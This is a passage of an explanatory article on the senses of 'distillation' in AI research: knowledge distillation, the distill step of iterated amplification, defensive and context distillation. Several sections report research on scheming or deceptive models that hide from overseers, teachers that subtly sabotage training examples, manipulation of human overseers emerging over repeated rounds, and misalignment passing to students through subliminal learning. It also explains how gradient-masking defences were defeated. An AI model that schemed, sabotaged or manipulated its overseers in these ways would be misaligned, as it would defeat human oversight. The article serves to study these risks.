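# "Distillation" in AI safety: the history of the word and its different meanings

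## Knowledge distillation: training one model on another's outputs

"Distillation" is the name of several different procedures in AI research. People who work on AI safety meet at least five of them:

- Knowledge distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher.
- The distill step in Paul Christiano's proposal for building safe AI, iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), trains a fast model to do what a slow combination of a person and many model calls can do.
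- Defensive distillation trains a classifier on the probabilities of another of the same design, to make it harder to fool with altered inputs.
- Context distillation trains a model to behave without a prompt as it behaves with the prompt.
- Research distillation means rewriting existing research so that it is easier to understand.

Since 2025 some AI companies have also used the word as an accusation, against rivals who train on their models' outputs without permission.

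These uses differ in what the source is, what is transferred from it, what receives it, and why. Most of the other uses borrow from knowledge distillation. In its original form, a large trained model or a group of models supplies a set of probabilities to a smaller model, so that the system takes less compute to run.

### Model compression and the new name

One reliable way to make a machine-learning system more accurate is to train a group of models, called an ensemble, on the same task and average their predictions. This takes a lot of computation because every prediction requires running every model. In 2006, Cristian Buciluă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil proposed a remedy in "Model Compression". *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (Ba and Caruana, 2014) describes their method as passing unlabelled data through the ensemble, recording the scores it produces, and training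 a small neural network on those scores instead of the original labels. Some of the small networks of 2006 had a thousandth of the ensemble's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and were often just as accurate.

Ba and Caruana compared training a small network directly on the labels with training it to mimic other models, using a standard speech corpus. A shallow network with about 12 million parameters had an error rate of 23.1% on speech sounds when trained on the labels. A shallow network of about the same size had an error rate of 21.6% when trained to mimic an ensemble of nine deeper networks. So a network of that size could represent the better solution, but ordinary training did not produce it. Ba and Caruana already used the words "teacher" and "student".

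Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) introduced the word "distillation" in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, and credited Caruana's group with the strategy. They wrote of a "cumbersome" model and a "distilled" one, but the paper gives no reason for the choice of term. The nearest thing to an explanation is a slide in their talk *Dark knowledge*, which compares the training data, the big ensemble and the small production model to a planet, paydirt and gold, and also to leaves, a caterpillar and a butterfly. Both comparisons describe getting something small and useful out of something bulky, though neither refers to distilling a liquid.

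According to Quanta Magazine's *How Distillation Makes AI Models Smaller and Cheaper* (2025), a conference rejected the paper by Hinton and colleagues, and Vinyals turned to other topics for a time. Google's research site lists the paper under a workshop. The idea itself dates from 2006, although Quanta Magazine gives 2015. The 2015 paper introduced the name and a more general way of passing on the teacher's scores.

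### How the method works

A classifier ends its computation with one raw score, or logit, for each possible answer. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the raw score of answer i, qᵢ is its probability, and T is the temperature. Normally T is 1. A higher T shrinks the differences between the scores before the exponential magnifies them, so the probability spreads more evenly. Suppose a teacher looks at a picture of a dog and gives the scores 6, 3 and 0 to "dog", "cat" and "car":

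| Possible answer | Raw score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 6 | 0.950 | 0.665 |
| cat | 3 | 0.047 | 0.245 |
| car | 0 | 0.002 | 0.090 |

An ordinary label, or hard target, contains only the word "dog". The teacher's full set of probabilities, or soft target, also shows that this picture looks far more like a cat than like a car. The soft target contains this information even at T = 1, but the probabilities of both wrong answers are so close to zero that a student can get them wrong while barely increasing its loss, the number that training tries to reduce. Suppose a student gives "dog" exactly the teacher's probability at whichever temperature is in use, but splits the remainder evenly between "cat" and "car". At T = 1, missing the resemblance to a cat puts its loss only 0.025 above the best possible value. At T = 3 the excess is 0.037, which a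 correction described below multiplies by nine, to 0.33, about thirteen times the excess at T = 1.

Real soft targets can be much more lopsided than this. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, the teacher assigns one handwritten 2 a one-in-a-million probability of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion probability of being a 7, while for another 2 the two probabilities may be reversed. The ratios between these tiny probabilities show which 2s look like 3s and which look like 7s. Hinton called such information "dark knowledge".

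Distillation starts with a trained teacher and a "transfer set" of examples, which can be the original training data or unlabeled data. The researcher runs the teacher on each example at a high temperature and records its output probabilities as soft targets. The student then trains on the same examples at the same temperature. Its loss is the cross-entropy between the teacher's probabilities p and its own probabilities q, −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ, which is smallest when q equals p.

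If the correct labels are available, Hinton and colleagues found it better to use them as well, in a loss with two parts:

loss = (1 − w) · T² · (cross-entropy with the soft targets, at temperature T) + w · (cross-entropy with the correct labels, at temperature 1)

They generally got the best results when w, the weight on the labels, was considerably smaller than the weight on the teacher's outputs. A small student cannot match the teacher exactly, and the labels make it err towards the right answer.

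The factor T² keeps the two parts in proportion. Training adjusts each of the student's scores, zᵢ, according to the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as that score changes. For the soft part, the gradient is (qᵢ − pᵢ)/T. At high temperatures, the difference qᵢ − pᵢ also shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T, because the probabilities move closer together. If there are N possible answers, the teacher's scores are vᵢ, and both sets of scores average zero, the gradient is roughly (zᵢ − vᵢ)/(N·T²). Without a correction, doubling an already high temperature would cut the soft part's gradient to about a quarter, so anyone trying different temperatures would unintentionally change the balance between the two parts.

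Under the same approximation, distillation's gradient is proportional to zᵢ − vᵢ, as it is when the student is trained to match the teacher's raw scores directly, the method Caruana's group had used. Matching raw scores is therefore the high-temperature limit of distillation. At lower temperatures, training puts little weight on matching very negative scores. Those scores may be noise or may hold useful information, and Hinton and colleagues treated this as a question to answer by experiment.

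The softened probabilities are needed only during training, so the student goes back to T = 1 afterward. Dividing every score by the same positive number doesn't change the order of the scores, so the temperature affects the student's confidence but not its top answer.

### The experiments of 2015

The first tests used MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. A large network with two hidden layers of 1,200 units made 67 errors on the test set. It was trained with dropout, which switches off random units to prevent memorising, and on images shifted by a pixel or two. A smaller network with 800 units per layer, trained without dropout or shifted images, made 146 errors. When Hinton and colleagues trained the small network to match the large one's soft targets at a temperature of 20, it made 74 errors. It learned most of what the large network had gained from the shifted images,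 although its own training images were not shifted.

The undistilled small network was a weak baseline, since it had no protection against memorising, and some of the improvement could have come from soft targets acting as a general restraint. Another test makes it hard to believe that this was all. The researchers removed every 3 from the transfer set. The student made 206 errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes in the test set. Most came from a single number, the student's built-in bias for the answer "3", which was far too low because 3 had never been the right answer. Once the researchers raised that bias, the student got 98.6% of the threes right. No general restraint could teach a network the shape of a digit it has never seen. That information had to come through the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher attached to other digits. (The researchers did choose the size of the correction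 by looking at test performance, so the exact figure is a little flattering.)

The speech experiment used a slightly outdated version of the network behind Android's voice search. Ten copies, each starting from different random values, learned from about 2,000 hours of speech. Frame accuracy, the share of short slices of sound that a model assigns to the right category, was 58.9% for the baseline network, 61.1% for the ensemble of ten, and 60.8% for a single distilled network. The distilled network achieved over 80% of the ensemble's gain while needing a tenth of the computation to run. It was as large as each of its teachers, so distillation did not always mean training a smaller network, even in the paper that named it. Transcription improved less, with the word error rate falling from 10.9% to 10.7% for both the ensemble and the distilled network.

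Soft targets also helped the speech network learn from little data. When it was trained on 3% of the recordings with ordinary labels, its accuracy peaked at 44.5% and then fell. With soft targets on the same 3%, its accuracy settled at 57.0%. This shows how much information soft targets can carry, but the method still needed all the recordings to train the teacher.

### From probabilities to sampled text

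The name spread quickly. The *‘knowledge distillation’ directory*, a bibliography on the writer Gwern's website, lists the papers "Policy Distillation" (2015) and "Dataset Distillation" (2018). In 2019 developers released DistilBERT, a smaller version of Google's language model BERT. The change that matters most for later disputes was in what the teacher model passes to the student model.

A language model is a classifier applied repeatedly. At each position it gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, picks one and moves on. The 2015 method therefore applies almost unchanged, with a soft target at every position. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, tried this on machine translation and called it word-level distillation. They suspected that it missed something, because a translation has to work as a whole and one wrong word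 can spoil the rest. They wanted the student to match the teacher's probabilities for complete sentences. There are far too many possible sentences to list, so they replaced the whole distribution with a single sentence. They trained a teacher, had it translate the training set, and trained the student on those translations as if people had written them. The teacher used beam search, which keeps several promising partial translations at each step to approximate the most likely full translation.

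Training the student on the teacher's translations worked better than training it to match the teacher's word probabilities (word-level distillation). On English-to-German translation, a student with 84 million parameters that chose the most likely word at each step scored 14.7 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, after ordinary training. It scored 15.4 after word-level distillation and 18.9 after training on the teacher's translations. The teacher, which had 221 million parameters and used beam search, scored 19.5 but ran at a tenth of the student's speed.

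The student learned from only a small part of the teacher's probability distribution. On average, the teacher's most likely sentence held about 1.3% of the probability, and the top five together held 2.8%. As a result, the student's own distribution became much narrower. Its top translation held 16.9% of the probability, compared with 0.9% for the same network after ordinary training. The student also became worse at predicting the human translations word by word, even as its own translations improved. Kim and Rush suggested that the student did well because it used its limited capacity on the region around the teacher's best answer, and the figures are consistent with that explanation.

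*Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Non-autoregressive Machine Translation* (2019) describes the procedure in terms of the older theory, as distillation over whole sentences with the temperature approaching zero. In the dog example, a temperature near zero turns the three probabilities into 1, 0 and 0, so the student again trains on a hard target, but one supplied by the teacher.

Training on random samples of the teacher's answers, instead of only the most likely ones, need not lose any information if there are enough samples. As Kim and Rush pointed out, the average over many random draws gives the full sentence-level loss. But this can take many samples. With the scores above and T = 1, "car" would appear about once in 420 draws, while a soft target gives its probability in a single example. For long answers to difficult questions, a student is trained on at most a handful of the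 teacher's possible answers, but these include every step of the working, which no single set of probabilities over labels contains.

Training on sampled outputs also needs much less access to the teacher. Matching probabilities requires the teacher's scores for each token, while training on text requires only sending the teacher questions and keeping the replies. A Quanta Magazine article says that distillation proper needs the teacher's "innards", which an outsider cannot get from a closed model, and calls learning from answers an "almost Socratic" version. In practice people call both distillation, as the article itself does when it discusses Sky-T1, a reasoning model that a Berkeley laboratory says it trained for under $450.

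### Two current senses

The strict sense is still in use, especially in pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a language model. Some teams had reported that distillation produced better models at this stage, while at least one had reported worse ones. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, a study from Apple, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) tried to determine when distillation is worthwhile. They trained teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, with the students trained only to match the teachers' token probabilities. They then fitted a formula that predicts a student's loss from its size, the amount of text it is trained on and the teacher's loss.

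Whether distillation is better than ordinary training on text depends mostly on whether a teacher has to be trained for just one student. If a teacher already exists, or will have other uses, distillation produces a better student with the same amount of computation, up to a threshold that rises with the student's size. Beyond that threshold, ordinary training catches up. If the teacher has to be trained for just one student, ordinary training is better at any compute budget. Past a certain point, a stronger teacher produces a worse student, an effect known as the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues attribute this to the difference in learning ability between the two models, which is only partly a matter of size. In some runs, the student outperformed its teacher.

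The best temperature in their experiments was 1. Kim and Rush had found the same for translation, after trying 1, 1.5 and 2. Raising the temperature, which was central to the 2015 method, seems to matter much less for language, probably because a text can usually continue in many reasonable ways and the teacher's probabilities are already spread out.

These results apply to students trained to match a teacher's probabilities during pretraining, and they measure success by how well the student predicts web text. Reports of them often use the looser definition of distillation. Clark, in *Import AI 400* (2025), a newsletter issue on the Apple study, describes distillation as taking some outputs from a very big model and training a smaller one on them, and gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek's rumoured use of OpenAI's reasoning text. He then presents the study as a guide to choosing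 between distillation and supervised fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), but the study compared distillation with ordinary pretraining. The experiments also did not include a student that learns from a few hundred thousand sampled answers, so it is unclear whether the study's thresholds hold in that case.

Nathan Lambert, who works on open language models at the research institute Ai2, described the looser sense in *The distillation panic*, a 2026 Interconnects essay in which he argues against the phrase "distillation attacks". He says distillation colloquially means "using the outputs from a stronger model to train a smaller model". He describes two common forms in post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into a useful assistant. In one, the stronger model is a general source of data, writing answers to instructions, judging which of two answers is better,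 or checking answers during reinforcement learning. The other transfers a particular skill, such as mathematics or coding.

Using a stronger model as a judge or checker stretches the word "distillation" further than training on its sampled text does, since a student can learn from its verdicts without copying its writing. Lambert also describes a more indirect case, in which a developer uses a GPT model to produce training data for a small model that converts PDFs into clean text, runs the small model over many documents, and trains a third model from scratch on the result. Lambert asks whether the third model is distilled from GPT and leaves the question open. It plainly is not in the narrow 2015 sense, because its training data is mostly the words of whoever wrote the documents.

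## The distill step in Christiano's alignment proposal

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, designed iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) to train AI on tasks that people can neither do well nor easily judge. Its distill step can use much the same training method as knowledge distillation, but Christiano's plan also requires the student to acquire its teacher's good intentions as well as its skill.

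### The loop

To train a model, a developer needs a way to judge its output. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph. A design for a city's transit system is harder to judge, because no one person can take in everything relevant and the results take years to arrive. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) calls such tasks "beyond human scale". Developers often use a measurable substitute, such as users' reported satisfaction, but a model trained hard enough to increase that measure may learn to manipulate users.

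IDA tries to build the missing training signal out of things a person can do. The whole scheme fits on one line, which the developer repeats:

A ← Distill(Amplify(H, A))

H is a person and A is the current model. Amplify(H, A) is H working with many copies of A. Distill trains a model to do what that team does, but faster, and that model becomes the new A.

Suppose a human, H, wants to build a superhuman personal assistant. H first trains a model, A₀, to do the job as H would. A₀ is no better than H, but it is faster and H can run many copies. H gives one copy the client's meeting schedule, another the lunch order and another the household budget, then combines their answers. H and the copies make better decisions as a team than H does alone, but the team uses many times as much computation as a single copy. H then trains A₁ to reproduce the team's decisions with much less computation. Next,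 H works with copies of A₁ and trains A₂ to reproduce the decisions of that new team.

The safety argument is an induction. If A₀ is aligned, meaning that it tries to do what H wants, then H working with copies of A₀ should be aligned too. If training introduces no misalignment, A₁ should also be aligned, and the same reasoning applies to each later model. The argument requires that, in every round, a group of aligned helpers acts as an aligned whole and training carries that alignment into the next model.

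In a 2017 post, *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano pointed out that training with this structure had just succeeded in Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learns a function p, which predicts the move it will choose, and a function v, which predicts who will win. Before each move, it runs 1,600 steps of tree search, using p and v to decide which continuations to explore, and so finds better moves than p would alone. Training then adjusts p to predict directly the move that the search chose. As p improves, the search gets stronger and gives p better moves to predict. The search corresponds to Amplify, and p and v together correspond to A.

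The analogy is weaker in one respect, because IDA has no outside signal of success. Every game of Go has a winner, even between bad players, so the program keeps getting a signal that doesn't depend on its own evaluations. In IDA, the standard for a good answer comes from how H splits up questions and combines the replies. A commenter on the post raised this difference, and the person who replied agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable.

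### Where the name came from

The word "distillation" was a late addition to the proposal. Christiano had published ALBA, a more specific version of the scheme, in 2016. In March 2017 he described the general strategy as two building blocks. One was already called "capability amplification". The other turned a slow, benign process into a fast, benign one, and he called it reward learning plus robustness, after the techniques it would need. In the AlphaGo Zero post of October 2017, he described training A to "bypass" the expensive process.

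The name "Iterated Distillation and Amplification" seems to come from an early 2018 guest post summarising the scheme, whose writer presented it as a label chosen for the occasion. In their 2018 paper, Christiano and his co-authors call the method Iterated Amplification. They explain it without the word "distill" and do not cite Hinton and colleagues. They describe it as closest to Expert Iteration and AlphaZero, which train a network to copy the results of a search. The guest post's writer probably borrowed a word that machine-learning researchers already knew, but the method itself has different origins. Christiano later used "distillation" too, for any procedure in which a strong expert trains an efficient agent.

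One writer, who wanted to apply the idea to teams of forecasters, complained that "distillation" implies compression, when what matters is that one system learns what another knows. The suggested replacement, "instillation", did not catch on. The complaint is fair as far as IDA goes. The student need not be smaller than the models in the team, and in the 2018 experiment a single network played both parts. The saving comes from calling a model once instead of many times. (Context distillation is a small case of the same loop, with a prompt in place of the team.)

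### The 2018 experiment

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five toy problems, with a hand-coded algorithm in the role of H. One problem starts with a permutation of 64 items, a rule that sends each item to another, and asks where an item ends up after the rule is applied k times, for k up to about 64. The algorithm can only split this question into smaller ones. If k is 12, it queries the model for where the item lands after 6 steps, and then for where that second item lands after 6 more. The final answer they produce together becomes a training example for the model.

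At first the model answers at random, and the team can handle only two or three steps, which the algorithm can look up. Once the model has learned those, the team can handle four to seven. The model then learns these, and the range roughly doubles each time.

To avoid consulting H too often, the researchers trained a second network to imitate the way H splits questions and combines answers, and this network produced most of the training data. H therefore answered only 6,000 to 24,000 queries, depending on the problem, whereas a network trained directly on correct answers needed tens of millions of them. The loop solved all five problems almost as quickly as the directly trained network, but it used about twice as much computation per question because it had to generate its own training answers.

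The student was always less accurate than the team it copied. The team was slightly less accurate at each level than the student was at the level below, because it needed several correct answers from the student for each of its own. These losses can build up. If a model got 99% of the shortest questions right, and each doubling in length required two correct answers with no way to repair errors, its accuracy after five doublings would be 0.99³², or about 72%. Continued training prevented losses this large here, but Christiano had warned in 2017 that the chance of a model no longer being benign might grow exponentially over the rounds.

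The experiment could not test for that, since the algorithm had no values to pass on. But the student in the experiment learned only which answer goes with which question, without seeing how the team split the question up. As the paper points out, the student may reach the same answer by a completely different route. A person who trusts the team because she directed each step therefore can't automatically trust a student that learned only the results.

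### Imitation or reward

The definition of Distill leaves the training method open. In the 2018 experiment, the student learned to predict the team's answers, which is much the same as training on sampled outputs. The team could instead score the student's own attempts, and the student could learn to earn higher scores through reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would work this way. This method has much less in common with knowledge distillation, because the student can discover answers that the team would never have written but would rate highly, including answers that mislead the team.

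One reader of the guest post thought the imitation version was safe, reasoning that imitating a group of people is safe, but thought the reward version was unsafe and asked for separate names. Hubinger (2020) gives them separate names in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. "Imitative amplification" trains the model to imitate the team. With unlimited data, model size and training time, the model would converge on the behaviour of an enormous tree of people consulting one another. Hubinger lists "approval-based amplification", which uses the team's approval as the reward, as a separate proposal.

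Christiano came to prefer training the student with rewards rather than by imitation. He has argued that imitation noticeably worsens the student's performance and leaves odd artefacts in its behaviour. He thinks rewards are about as safe, as long as the overseer judges each action on its merits and the reward does not depend on what happens after the student carries it out. If he is right, findings about knowledge distillation apply mainly to the imitation-based version of IDA, which he no longer prefers.

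### Objections to the distill step

Another commenter on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* wrote that an arbitrary supervised learning step is not safe, and that making the distill step safe looked like the hardest challenge of the approach. A reply listed three techniques Christiano had proposed for the worst case: searching for inputs that make the model misbehave, proving properties of the model mathematically, and inspecting its internal workings. The commenter accepted that these might make the step safe but doubted that the resulting models could compete with unrestricted ones. The commenter gave a 10% chance that an aligned IDA agent would take at most five times as long to build as an unrestricted agent, and a 60% chance that it would take at most a hundred times as long. In 2017, Christiano had put the chance that the basic strategy would eventually produce benign, state-of-the-art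 agents at "perhaps as high as 50%". All these numbers are guesses, and the commenter knew of no strong evidence either way.

A second criticism is that the copy may not be trustworthy. A perfect imitation of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the person, but training never produces a perfect imitation, and nobody knows how quickly trustworthiness declines as the copy gets worse. A slightly less clever copy might be fine, but one that is only good enough to fool a human judge could have any flaw the judge can't detect. For example, a program that solves a Rubik's Cube might also manipulate the computer's memory to send out phone signals, and someone who tested only its solutions would never find out. Imitating a person very closely may also require a learner more capable than that person, in which case the developer needs a powerful and trustworthy AI before the scheme can begin.

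Christiano agrees that perfect imitation is implausible and says he does not depend on it. In his plan, the amplified team is smarter than the student and can examine its reasoning as well as its answers. The student may make many mistakes, as long as it is not pursuing a harmful goal of its own. He has said he would largely give up hope for the approach if this kind of oversight, or reliable behaviour in the worst case, proved impossible. The argument for the step therefore rests on safeguards that ordinary knowledge distillation lacks. Hubinger adds one such safeguard to imitative amplification by having the team check the model for deception whenever the training target changes. However, he notes that a student could become stronger than its targets by compressing what they do, and that a deceptive student might still be able to hide from a stronger overseer.

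Stuart Armstrong, in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, has "no real objections" to the distill step. He expects it to introduce small errors at most, and thinks experiments are needed to determine whether it works. But he argues that "preserving alignment" is not a meaningful goal. A spam filter is aligned as long as all it can do is filter spam. If A₁ behaves well on A₀'s tasks, that is little evidence of how it will behave on harder tasks with more options.

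Armstrong also describes how repeated rounds could produce a manipulative model without anyone intending it. Suppose H asks many copies for a plan and stops as soon as one offers a plan H likes. Distilling that process favours whatever produces acceptable answers fastest, and after a few more rounds the models may be experts at manipulating H. A commenter replied that Christiano hopes to pass on a disposition to help the user and keep the user in control, which is simpler than a full set of values and might survive small errors better. The commenter added that this advantage "may well be a mirage".

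### Subliminal learning

Later experiments on knowledge distillation suggest that a student's accuracy is a poor guide to what else it inherits from its teacher. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) notes that distillation can change how truthful or biased a model is while its accuracy stays much the same.

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported a surprising effect called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. A researcher tells a teacher model that it loves cats, then asks it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. A filter discards any reply that contains anything else. A student model trains on about 10,000 of the remaining replies without ever seeing the instruction about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the trained student tends to say "cat".

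Subliminal learning can be fragile. Nief and colleagues worked mostly with LoRA, a form of training that saves compute by adjusting a small add-on to the model and leaving its original weights alone. In one test, a student model answered "wolves" 50.4% of the time, against 8.9% before training, but only 12.9% when they removed the standard system prompt used during training. They found no effect when they trained all of the model's weights, and concluded that subliminal learning is a by-product of LoRA.

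*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes an explanation of how a preference can pass from teacher to student through numbers. Telling the teacher to love cats shifts its internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it picks. A student with the same internals can best predict those numbers by learning a similar shift, which also makes it fond of cats. When the researchers removed that direction from the teacher's activity while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the preference reached the student. The explanation also suggests why the teacher and student usually have to be versions of the same model, since different models represent "cat" differently.

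A shared base model helps subliminal learning a great deal but isn't strictly necessary. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) used small models of 160 million parameters whose starting weights and order of training data could be varied. It compared each student with control students taught by an unbiased teacher. The gains below are medians among the runs in which the student's preference exceeded that of every control.

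| What teacher and student shared | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training data only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Tang and colleagues also found the effect when they trained all of a model's weights, so it can't be purely a by-product of LoRA.

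Misalignment can pass from teacher to student in the same way as an animal preference. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained teachers on one narrow kind of harmful answer, such as bad medical advice, which made them misbehave more widely. Students that started from the same original model then learned from these teachers on harmless prompts. In one version, the students wrote all of the text, and the teacher supplied only the probability it would have given to each word they chose. These students still became misaligned, and more so than students trained on the teacher's own answers. Filtering the text for harmful content gives little protection in this case, because the teacher influences the student through the probabilities and writes none of the text.

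Askin and colleagues also found the reverse effect, in which an aligned teacher restored the alignment of a misaligned student. Of the results in these experiments, this is the closest to what IDA needs. The conditions are also partly similar, because the student in IDA would probably share a base model with the copies in the team. Traits that nobody can see in the team's answers might therefore pass from each model to the next. This would help if the first model were sound, but it would also preserve any hidden defect.

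However, the person in the team, H, shares no weights with the student, so H's values can reach it only through what the team does. The experiments also used a single model as the teacher, ran for one round and measured average behaviour, whereas IDA needs alignment to last through many rounds, in ever more capable models, including in situations that nobody tested. The successful transfer of alignment between two copies of one model is only weak evidence for the imitation version, because this is an easy case, although a failure here would have been strong evidence against it.

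### Distilling to leave misalignment behind

In IDA, distillation must pass good values to the student, while in Ryan Greenblatt's proposal in Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* (2025), it must avoid passing on bad ones. Suppose a developer has a powerful model that may be scheming, meaning that it behaves well while secretly pursuing other goals. The developer takes a weaker model that is very unlikely to be scheming and trains it to imitate the powerful one on carefully chosen examples. If all goes well, the student gains the teacher's abilities without any scheming. The student is weaker only in its initial abilities, and by default it is about as large as the teacher. In the central case, it is the teacher's own base model from before reinforcement learning.

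Greenblatt is hopeful because the developer has more control the second time. The original training may have needed tasks on which the model learned to cheat for reward, and the cheating may have led to scheming. Once a capable model exists, the developer can have it demonstrate its skills on tasks where it doesn't cheat, and filter out any examples of cheating. The developer can also try several times, because copying what a model gained from reinforcement learning takes far less compute than the reinforcement learning did.

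Greenblatt lists several ways this could fail. The teacher might sabotage some of the examples too subtly for anyone to notice. Training might favour scheming in any model that is smart enough and appears to perform well, whatever the examples. Or the examples might carry so much information about the teacher that the student ends up with the same internal structure, even though no single example contains anything bad. Subliminal learning is evidence for the last possibility, and it is a particular problem for the central case, because a student that shares the teacher's base model is most likely to pick up hidden traits. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, tested the idea with an animal preference as a stand-in for misalignment, and found ways to transfer mathematical skill with much less of the preference. Greenblatt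 rates techniques of this kind as "mildly to moderately promising".

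## Defensive, context and research distillation

Like IDA, defensive distillation and context distillation still use a teacher and a student but change the purpose of the training. Research distillation involves no training. It keeps only the idea of extracting what matters, in this case for a human reader to learn from.

### Defensive distillation

Small changes to an image, often too small for a person to notice, can make a neural network misclassify it. For example, someone could alter the digits on a cheque so that a bank's software reads a larger amount. Researchers call these altered inputs adversarial examples. To find one, an attacker usually uses a gradient, which measures how the network's output changes as each pixel changes. The attacker can then work out which pixels to alter, and in which direction, to make a wrong answer more likely.

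Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a defence in four steps:

1. Train a network on labelled images at a high temperature T.
2. Run it on the same images at the same temperature and record its probabilities as soft targets.
3. Train a second network of the same design on those soft targets, again at temperature T.
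4. Use the second network at T = 1.

The student is as large as its teacher, because the aim is to resist attacks rather than to save computation. Papernot and colleagues reasoned that soft targets, which help a small network generalise, should also keep a network from fitting its training images too tightly, making it less sensitive to small changes in its input. They also showed that a higher temperature shrinks the gradients if the raw scores stay the same. They expected the lower sensitivity to persist after the temperature was set back to 1, but wrote that this needed further formal analysis.

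The researchers first tested the defence on 100 images from each of two collections. They tried to make the network misclassify every image as each of the nine wrong classes, altering at most 112 of the image's input values. On handwritten digits, the attack succeeded 95.89% of the time against an ordinary network and 0.45% of the time against one distilled at T = 100. On small colour photographs, the rate fell from 87.89% to 5.11%. Accuracy on unaltered images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. Higher temperatures generally seemed to protect better. For the digits, the attack's success rate was 91% at T = 1, about 25% at T = 5 and 1.34% at T = 20. The following July, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also worked against the fast gradient sign method, a quick attack that shifts every pixel slightly.

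The gradients had almost vanished, but for a reason that offers little protection. Suppose a student learns, at T = 20, to give two classes the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The first is nine times the second, so the raw scores divided by 20 must differ by ln 9, or about 2.2, and the raw scores by about 44. At T = 1 the scores are no longer divided by 20, so the ratio between the probabilities becomes 9²⁰, and the second class gets a probability of about 1/9²⁰, or 8 × 10⁻²⁰. The gradient of this probability equals the gradient of the gap between the scores multiplied by q₁q₂/T, where q₁ and q₂ are the two probabilities. That factor is 0.0045 at T = 20 and about 8 × 10⁻²⁰ at T = 1, which leaves an attacker almost no gradient to follow. With T = 100 in training, the second probability would be about 4 × 10⁻⁹⁶, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic.

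The adversarial examples still exist, however. An ordinary network that gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at T = 1 has scores about 2.2 apart. The distilled network's scores are twenty times as far apart, but if training has only scaled them up, changing a pixel also moves them twenty times as much, so the same change to the image closes the gap. Changing the temperature also doesn't affect which score is highest, so any image that fools the student at T = 20 also fools it at T = 1.

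Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, two security researchers at Berkeley, demonstrated this within months in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016). They modified a standard attack by shrinking the scores before the softmax and making two other minor changes. The attack then succeeded on 96.4% of digit images, altering 4.7% of the pixels on average.

In August, Carlini and Wagner (2016) published a longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. They found that the absolute values of the scores added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at T = 100. They designed new attacks that work on the raw scores, and these succeeded on every image they tried from both collections. Fooling the digit network took 19 altered pixels on average with the defence and 16 without it. Varying the training temperature from 1 to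 100 had no visible effect on how much they had to change an image.

Carlini and Wagner also attacked the distilled network without using its gradient. They made adversarial images on an ordinary network, pushing each one until that network was very confident of the wrong answer, and then tested them on the distilled network. When the confidence was high enough, all of the images fooled the distilled network too, although they had to be pushed further than images that fooled a second ordinary network. Dividing the scores by T made an older attack work again, as the explanation predicts, but it did not do the same for the fast gradient sign method, and they could not say why.

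Researchers now call this kind of failure gradient masking: the defence hides the gradient and leaves the weakness in place. Some of the original researchers accepted in *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) that attackers could evade the method, and proposed a variant. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) also cites a test on networks that process text, where the defence made little or no difference. A more recent comparison, *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2024), repeats the verdict of 2016, that defensive distillation resists simple attacks such as the fast gradient sign method and fails against Carlini and Wagner's. That makes it a poor defence against anyone who knows it is in use. (Despite the name, it has nothing to do with the measures AI companies take to stop rivals from distilling their models.)

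### Context distillation

A developer can change how a language model behaves by placing instructions or examples before the user's text. But the model then has to process that prompt every time, and the prompt takes up part of the context window, the limited amount of text that the model can read at once. Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced context distillation in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) to get the effect without the prompt. They wanted an assistant that was "helpful, honest, and harmless". Their prompt consisted of fourteen invented conversations, 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. This prompt left only about 1,500 tokens of the 8,192-token window for other text.

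The obvious alternative is to train the model on the conversations themselves, but this has a different effect. Askell and colleagues illustrate the difference with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model that has the list as its prompt expects 64 next. A model trained on the list learns to expect text that resembles the list, and will not open with 64. Context distillation instead trains the model to predict ordinary text as if it had just read the prompt:

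L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

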